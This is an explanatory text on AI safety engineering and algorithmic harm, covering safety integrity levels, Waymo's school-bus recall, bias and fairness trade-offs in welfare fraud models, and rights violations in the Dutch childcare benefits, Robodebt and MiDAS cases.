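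### Dangerous failures per hour

In industries with a long history of fatal accidents, engineers ask how often a machine fails dangerously rather than what percentage of its outputs are correct.

A factory robot may have a sensor that must stop it when a person steps into its work area. If the sensor stops the robot when nobody is there, the factory loses some production, and IEC 61508 treats this as a safe failure. If it does not stop the robot when someone is there, the failure is dangerous.

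IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions like this one. Safety integrity is the probability that a safety function will work when needed. For functions in continuous or frequent use, each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 1 million | 114 years |
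| SIL 3 | below 1 in 10 million | 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 100 million | 11,000 years |

Engineers choose the level from the risk, so a function that protects many lives needs a higher one.

High accuracy alone can fall far short of what these rates require. A camera system that looks for people ten times a second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. At 99.99% accuracy, 3.6 of them are wrong every hour, or 3.6 million in a million hours. To reach SIL 2, engineers would have to ensure that at most one of those 3.6 million errors becomes a dangerous failure. They might compare several images before trusting a result, add a second type of sensor, or make the robot stop whenever the sensors disagree.

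That last measure is fail-safe behaviour, in which a fault puts the machine into a state where it cannot hurt anyone. A railway signal that turns red when it loses power works the same way. But a fail-safe design depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses, their software had no fault that it could detect.

The hourly limits are also hard to apply to AI. They were designed for random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Software does not wear out, and a fault in it causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes design and testing methods, which are stricter at higher levels. Most of these methods depend on engineers being able to write down what each part of a program should do, which they cannot do for a neural network that learned from examples. The 2010 edition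 of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers cases in which nothing is broken but the AI's output is not good enough for the situation. Developers derive requirements for the AI component from what the whole vehicle must do to be safe. They then check the training data against those requirements, test the component and keep monitoring it on the road. They also have to present their evidence in a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

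Engineers call a complete argument for a system's safety a safety case. It consists of a claim, for example that a car will stay stopped for a school bus, and the reasons and evidence for it, such as simulations, track tests and field data. It should also list the assumptions behind the claim, such as that no other part of the software can make the car move while the bus's stop arm is out. An accuracy figure can be part of the evidence, but an outside reviewer needs the rest of the argument to see what the figure doesn't establish.

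### The rule of three

Tests and field data can support a claim about rare failures only if there is enough data. For example, software that checks prescriptions might make no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 tests at a hospital and still have a true failure rate above zero.

If the software fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. For small values of *p*, the solution is very close to

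*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If a hospital tests prescribing software on 3,000 cases and finds no dangerous mistakes, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the software's failure rate. Software that fails once in 1,000 cases would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty, so the hospital cannot safely rule out a rate at or just below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a million prescriptions a year would include about 1,000 dangerous mistakes.

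The tests must also include enough cases where an error could cause harm. If 2% of 3,000 test calls to the ambulance service are emergencies, the tests include just 60 chances to miss one. A system that catches all 60 could still miss up to 5% of emergencies.

Engineers would need three million hours without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone that a machine meets the SIL 2 limit, which is about 342 years for a single machine. A fleet of 1,000 could do it in about four months of continuous running, provided that nobody changed the software during that time. A clean record applies only to the version tested, because an update can introduce a failure that the old version never had.

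### Waymo's crash record and its recall

The view that good measured performance is not enough is harder to defend in Waymo's case, because its figures measure harm directly. The latest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares them with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

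| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

That amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The gap is widest for the worst outcomes, so Waymo's crashes are less severe as well as less frequent.

An outside study supports the general finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

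The comparison is imperfect, as Waymo acknowledges. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury figures. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. None of the cities gets much snow. These problems are unlikely to account for a gap as large as 95%, but they limit where the result applies.

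The strength of the evidence varies between cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of such crashes in each city. In Los Angeles, where it drove 67.1 million miles, the bound is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin the bound is 0.14 against a human rate of 0.17, but a stricter, two-sided confidence interval would erase that margin. In Atlanta, where it drove 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so there is not yet enough data to rule out that Waymo has a higher rate of serious-injury crashes there than human drivers.

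The school bus defect first appeared partway through this record, in a software release of August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo rolled the release out widely in mid-September. Earlier versions had driven millions of miles, but those miles could not have revealed the defect. The error reached a fleet of 3,067 cars, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one. A repair can spread just as fast, and Waymo updated all of the cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December, when it knew of 12 related traffic citations.

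Waymo believed that a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the cars kept passing school buses illegally. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by early December and 24 by mid-January. In one violation, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

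In November 2026 the regulator opened a formal query into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the repair.

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and Waymo's defenders could object to singling out its cars if the cars do this less often than people. In the incident of 12 January, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and five human drivers went past the same bus. Judging the objection requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars meet and how many they pass. The public does not have those numbers, and the regulator treats the total count of incidents as confidential.

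Waymo's violations do not appear in the crash rates because no car hit anyone while passing a bus. Other rare hazards are just as hard to see in an average. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records the separate recall that followed.

By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If regulators took the whole fleet off the road because of the school bus defect, and people drove those miles instead, more people would probably get hurt. The average is therefore a good reason to let the service continue while engineers work on the defect.

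The benefit of Waymo's cars does not justify leaving the defect in place, because the company has options besides running the cars as they are or handing the miles back to human drivers. It can run the same cars with better software. Until that software works, it can keep the cars away from schools when children are arriving and leaving, as the Austin district requested, and lose relatively few miles. It also matters that most of the benefit goes to passengers and other road users, while the danger from this defect falls on children at bus stops.

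The AI Act follows similar reasoning in requiring residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. Waymo does not rely on its average either. It uses its safety case to decide whether a software release is "safe enough" before the release goes on the road, and uses crash rates afterwards as a check. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding to go ahead with the recall.

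It is still unclear whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed.

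## How bias leads to discrimination

The danger from Waymo's school bus defect falls mainly on children, even though its cars make the roads safer on average. Other AI systems can also concentrate their errors on one group of people. This is sometimes unlawful discrimination, but a system can also discriminate without making more errors about any one group.

### Four things people call bias

Statistical bias is a systematic error in one direction. Suppose a benefit agency's software overestimates every claimant's income by 3%. The estimates are biased, but by the same percentage for everyone.

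A model has unequal error rates if it makes some type of error more often in one group than another. For example, a fraud model might wrongly flag 8% of honest people who apply in January and 4% of those who apply in June, because fraud is more common in January. Its risk scores could still match the actual rate of fraud in both months, so they need not be statistically biased. The month of application is also not a protected characteristic under discrimination law.

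Direct discrimination, in EU law, means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Some EU countries let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference, until the EU's Court of Justice ended this in its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment. Even if the insurers' predictions were equally accurate for both sexes, a careful young man paid more than a woman with the same driving record because of his sex.

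An AI system that takes sex as an input may discriminate directly. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) mentions an algorithm at Austria's public employment service that sorted unemployed people into three tiers based on gender, care obligations and other variables. To prove direct discrimination, a woman would still have to show that she was worse off because the algorithm used her gender.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme. The rule did not mention sex and involved no predictions that could be wrong, but most of the part-time workers were women. The Court of Justice held that the rule was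 unlawful unless the store had objective reasons for it that were unrelated to sex.

In a recent parallel, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile to look for grant fraud. The profile scored students on their type of education, age and how far they lived from their parents, and it disproportionately selected students with a migration background. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls the system discriminatory.

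Unequal error rates alone do not decide a legal case, because organisations can try to justify a disadvantage. If an agency's fraud model wrongly flagged 8% of honest people in one ethnic group and 4% in another, a claimant would have strong initial evidence of indirect discrimination, without having to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. The agency would then have to justify using the model.

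### Where bias comes from

One source of bias is unrepresentative data, as with the shortage of evidence on DERM for darker skin described earlier. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, skin AI trained mostly on images of light skin performs worse on darker skin, and so do the dermatologists who label the training images. Adding more photographs of dark skin would therefore help less than a developer might expect, unless biopsies confirm the labels.

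Data can also represent a region well on average but fit some of its people badly. SCORE2, a European calculator for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, uses average risk levels in four regions of Europe. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that SCORE2 performs worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

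Historical decisions are another source of bias. A fraud model usually learns from cases that caseworkers have already judged. If the caseworkers wrongly accused people from one ethnic group more often, the model learns to associate that group with fraud. The test data normally come from the same caseworkers, so the model can get a high accuracy score by repeating their mistakes.

Deleting ethnic origin from the inputs may not prevent discrimination, because other inputs, usually illustrated by postcodes, can act as proxies, variables that carry much of the same information. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model scored people on the languages they spoke, among many other things, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*.

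Removing a protected characteristic from a model can make it worse for the group the removal is meant to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared a disease-risk model with and without race as an input. The model relies partly on family history, which is recorded less completely for Black people. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

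A system's earlier outputs can also distort its later training data. Suppose the north and south of a city each have 1,000 claimants, and 5% of claimants in each half commit fraud. An old model sends investigators to 160 people in the north and 40 in the south, and they find eight fraudsters in the north and two in the south. If the agency trains its next model on proven fraud per claimant, the north will look four times as risky as the south, and the new model will send even more investigators to the north. The agency could spot the problem by comparing the share of investigations that find fraud, which is 5% in both places. It could also investigate some claimants at random, so that its data don't come only from people the model selected.

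### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A developer can also introduce bias by choosing the wrong thing to predict. A well-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

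The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated high cost as a sign of serious illness. But Black patients had worse access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than their health warranted. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, and cites an industry estimate that such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

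Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. If it had selected equally sick patients equally often, that share would have been 46.5%. About 12% of the patients in the sample were Black, so someone who looked only at selection rates might have thought the algorithm favoured Black patients.

An accuracy test would not have exposed the problem either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that such models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The fault was using cost to measure need, and a test that checks predictions against actual costs cannot detect it.

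Obermeyer's team contacted the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk score, but the gap was 84% smaller. This was an experiment, so it does not show how many hospitals later used a corrected version.

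Later researchers have looked for ways to catch such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method that compares possible targets, such as total costs and the number of active chronic conditions, before a developer chooses one. The method needed data on only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* found that giving a model more inputs can make its decisions worse if its target is a poor proxy, because the extra information may improve predictions of the proxy while worsening predictions of what users want to know.

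### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with good data and the right target, a developer has to decide which measures of performance to equalise between groups. Three reasonable choices are precision, recall and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-cases that the model wrongly flags. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that a model cannot equalise all three if the groups' base rates differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

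The proof takes a few steps. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, the model correctly flags recall × *p* × *N* people. For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who are not cases gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = recall × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

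Suppose a fraud model has 80% precision and 80% recall in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate of fraud is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Honest people | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In each group, four out of five flags are correct. But an honest person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B.

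The agency could accept a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups and keep recall at 80%. In group B, it would then wrongly flag 160 honest people instead of 40, and only half of its flags there would be correct. Or it could lower the false-positive rate in group A to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but it would catch only 20% of the fraudsters in that group. Neither option is obviously fairer than the original model.

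Chouldechova's result does not show whether the original model is lawful, which measure an agency should give up, or whether the base rates really differ. If the 50% figure comes from investigators who were too quick to accuse people in group A, the agency should correct its records before it considers any trade-off. The same arithmetic applies to caseworkers who sort claims into suspicious and unsuspicious ones, although few agencies calculate caseworkers' error rates.

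### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud after several Dutch scandals, including the childcare benefits affair. The model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of applications with errors.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Investigators were to examine anyone with a score above 0.56, and could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

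In its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
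| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. Equalising that measure does not give blameless people in both groups the same chance of being left alone. Judging by the figures, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants in each group, a blameless applicant's risk of being flagged would be about 19% in the Dutch group and 25% in the non-Dutch group.

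To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications needed investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications did not, and less weight to the rest. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tried to correct.

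Chouldechova's identity does not make this sort of outcome inevitable, although Lighthouse Reports says that mathematics guarantees it and that reducing one bias will always increase another. If the fraud model in the earlier example improved its precision from 80% to 90% in both groups, with recall unchanged, the false-positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to about 9% and 2%. The gap between the groups would shrink, and none of the three measures would get worse. Reweighting forces a trade-off more often because it gives the model no new information.

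In 2023 Amsterdam tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

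The research platform openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it analysed counts of the model's right and wrong outputs, though the city had to run the tests for it and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. On bias, "inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the same percentage gap appeared across more flags, chance would be a less likely explanation.

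Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

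Critics had objected long before the pilot. The Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He suggested that the city use an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

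Defenders of the model compare it with the caseworker process the city went back to. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described stopping the model as a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

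Chen's objection would be stronger if Smart Check had outperformed the caseworkers. It did not, so the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination, and stopping was reasonable. But rejecting the model does not justify ignoring the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

### The duties in Article 10

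If Amsterdam built Smart Check after the Annex III duties begin in December 2027, it would have to comply with the data rules in Article 10 of the EU AI Act. The city had already done much of what the article requires. Providers must look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the example of the north and south of a city.

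Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer that used health costs as a proxy for illness would have to state that assumption, so a reviewer could question it. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the place and setting of that use. If a provider does not train its system on data, these rules apply only to its testing data.

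Article 10 does not specify which fairness measure a provider should use or how large a gap is acceptable. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the lack of measurable criteria and proposes a public dashboard on which companies would report standard fairness measures. The paper analyses the 2021 draft, but its criticism also applies to the final text. A fixed measure would make companies easier to compare, but it would also make hospitals, banks and welfare offices resolve the conflict between measures in the same way, even though wrong flags and missed cases do very different kinds of damage in each.

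Testing for bias often requires sensitive data. A provider cannot directly compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnic origin. EU data protection law puts ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other information into "special categories", which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so Amsterdam could test for bias on those grounds without a special exception.

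In July 2026 the European Union moved the AI Act's exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. A provider may use such data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The provider must protect the data, restrict and document access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

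The new Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, under the same safeguards. Legislators reasoned that a deployer's own actions can cause bias. A benefit agency could now use data on ethnic origin to check whether a fraud model it bought wrongly flags one group of its claimants more often than others, though the article does not require it to do so. In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities had urged legislators to allow the exception only where strictly necessary and to limit it clearly, according to the National Law Review.

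Anyone who relies on the exception is not allowed to transfer the special-category data to other parties or give them access to it, which complicates outside audits. Amsterdam faced a similar problem when Lighthouse Reports asked to test Smart Check, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and sent back only totals for each group.

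## How wrong decisions violate individual rights

Amsterdam tried to spread its model's errors evenly between groups. But a person who wrongly loses a benefit has a complaint against the city even if the model treats every group alike.

### Why correct decisions do not offset a violation

Suppose the housing benefit agency decides 10,000 cases and gets 9,900 right. In each of the other 100, it stops an honest person's payments without asking any questions first. If one of those people falls behind with the rent and complains, the agency cannot answer by pointing to its 9,900 correct decisions, because those were about other people.

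In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges actions by total welfare, treats a whole society like one person, so that gains to some people make up for losses to others. Someone can sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist for years of healthy teeth, but only because the same person gets both. Rights protect people against this kind of trade-off between different people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game, because a person can insist on a right even when ignoring it would leave society slightly better off overall.

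The expected-harm formula in the ambulance example is a sum of this kind. It helps a public body choose between two systems, but it cannot settle whether that body has wronged a particular person.

Defenders of the agency could reply that anyone who makes thousands of decisions gets some wrong. Criminal courts convict innocent people, and a state that tolerated no wrongful convictions would have to stop holding trials. If caseworkers would wrongly stop 300 people's payments and the model would wrongly stop 100, someone who cares about rights seems to have a reason to prefer the model.

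Much of this is correct. In his 1981 essay "Principle, Policy, Procedure", Dworkin agreed that nobody has a right to the most accurate trial that money can buy, but he argued that people have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the injustice of punishing someone innocent. In a criminal court, the prosecution has to prove guilt, the accused can answer the charge before any punishment, and a higher court can overturn the conviction. An agency that cites the courts to defend its error rate should therefore offer comparable protection, in proportion to what the person stands to lose.

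An agency cannot make every decision correctly, but it can tell every claimant what it suspects and wait for an answer. If it cuts off a real fraudster without a hearing, it is right about the fraud but has still violated that person's right to a hearing. A wrong decision does not always violate a right. If the agency keeps paying an honest claimant while it investigates, asks about changes in their working hours and closes the file within a week, it has made a mistake but has probably violated no right.

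### The rights at stake

In the European Union, the main list is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds member states when they apply EU law.

| Right | Charter article | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 41 | An agency stops a benefit before the claimant can respond |
| Reasons | 41 | The letter alleges fraud but does not give the evidence |
| Effective remedy | 47 | An appeal takes so long that the claimant loses the home first |
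| Privacy and data protection | 7 and 8 | An agency passes an unfounded fraud label to other bodies |
| Social security and assistance | 34 | A claimant loses support that the law provides |
| Liberty | 6 | Police arrest someone because of a false face recognition match |

Article 41 addresses only EU institutions, but the Court of Justice applies similar principles to national authorities that carry out EU law. Countries outside the EU protect many of the same rights in their own law. The last example in the table is from the United States. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours.

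Most of these rights can be limited. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a state may limit a right if the limit is provided for by law, preserves the core of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Catching fraud is such an aim, so an agency may look at claimants' income records. But it must justify what it does to the people whose records it examines, and a high share of correct decisions in other cases does not justify it.

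### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, NL Times (2020) reported when a first parliamentary committee published its findings. Sending supporting documents late could also be enough, according to Dutch News (2023). The authority stopped the benefit without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid.

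Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money. If they could not account for all their childcare costs, they could lose the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not show payment of the last €200 might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, approved this all-or-nothing approach for years although it knew of the "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The court changed its position in October 2019.

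From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and help choose whom to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion.

The model did not create the all-or-nothing rule. Even if it had predicted perfectly which applications contained a mistake, the tax authority would have ruined some parents over a missing receipt. Testing the model's predictions could not have detected this injustice, because it lay in how the authority treated parents who were correctly flagged.

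A second committee of the Dutch House of Representatives blamed all three branches of government in its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). Parliament had passed laws that no longer distinguished fraud from mistakes, the authorities had acted unlawfully, and the courts had failed to protect people. The committee also found that authorities had made the damage worse by sharing risk scores without evidence to support them.

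Estimates of the number of people affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal grew over time. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) put it at 10,000 or more, some of whom had lost jobs, homes or marriages. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) put it at "tens of thousands" of parents. Some victims also had children taken into care, though this does not prove that the debt caused the removals. The government offered those parents free legal aid and a support team, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023).

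Correction has been slow and imprecise. The affair became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The government promised each affected family at least €30,000, a flat sum meant to spare parents a long individual review. Many were still waiting for effective compensation three years later, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The finance ministry also paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 people who were not really victims, according to sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Those payments would total at least €600 million. In January 2026 the government was still refusing to tell parents why it had labelled them fraudsters, according to a headline on NL Times' *benefits scandal* page.

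### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, which began in 2015, was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments to Australian welfare recipients dating back to the financial year 2010–11. The software, which used no machine learning, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

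Averaging works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the 13 fortnights of the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

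The government treated the average as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it, which could mean finding payslips that were several years old. By law, the government had to establish that a debt existed. *Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for an inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

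The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous appeals while the scheme was running. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the government continued to average everyone else's income.

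A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government has cancelled or refunded most of the debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025, about ten years after the scheme began, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

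### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, handled unemployment claims in the US state of Michigan. It checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and from October 2013 it could issue fraud decisions on its own. Like Robodebt, it applied fixed rules and did not learn from data.

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. Many people did not know they had been sent questions, but the system could treat a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The person then had to repay the benefit with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

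Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system also accused people without all the necessary information because of a fault in importing data. It ran like this for nearly two years without active human oversight.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state first reviewed the 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, which means MiDAS falsely accused more than 20,000 people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of about 47.5% for the cases reviewed that year, in which staff had played some part. The error rate was lower when staff were involved,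 but nearly half of the findings were still wrong.

A similar warning sign had appeared earlier in appeals, where judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). On its own, this figure would be weaker evidence, because people with a good defence may be more likely to appeal. Many others could not appeal in time because the agency had not properly notified them. The number of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016).

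The agency said in autumn 2015 that staff would start double-checking the system's findings. It later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed victims to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automated accusations.

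### Acting first and checking later

In all these cases, officials or software acted on a suspicion before anyone had verified it. The Dutch authority stopped benefits, Australia claimed debts, and Michigan imposed penalties. The people affected then had to prove their innocence, often with documents that were old or held by someone else. By the time an appeal succeeded, they might already have borrowed money, lost a home or paid the false debt.

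These cases are partly an argument for accuracy. Robodebt and MiDAS were so inaccurate that a check of a few hundred random cases would have exposed both, and more accurate systems would have spared most of their victims. But even with the same software, Michigan would have done far less harm if it had confirmed that people had received its questions and had a caseworker read the answers before it imposed a penalty. More accurate predictions would have done little to help the Dutch parents caught by the all-or-nothing rule.

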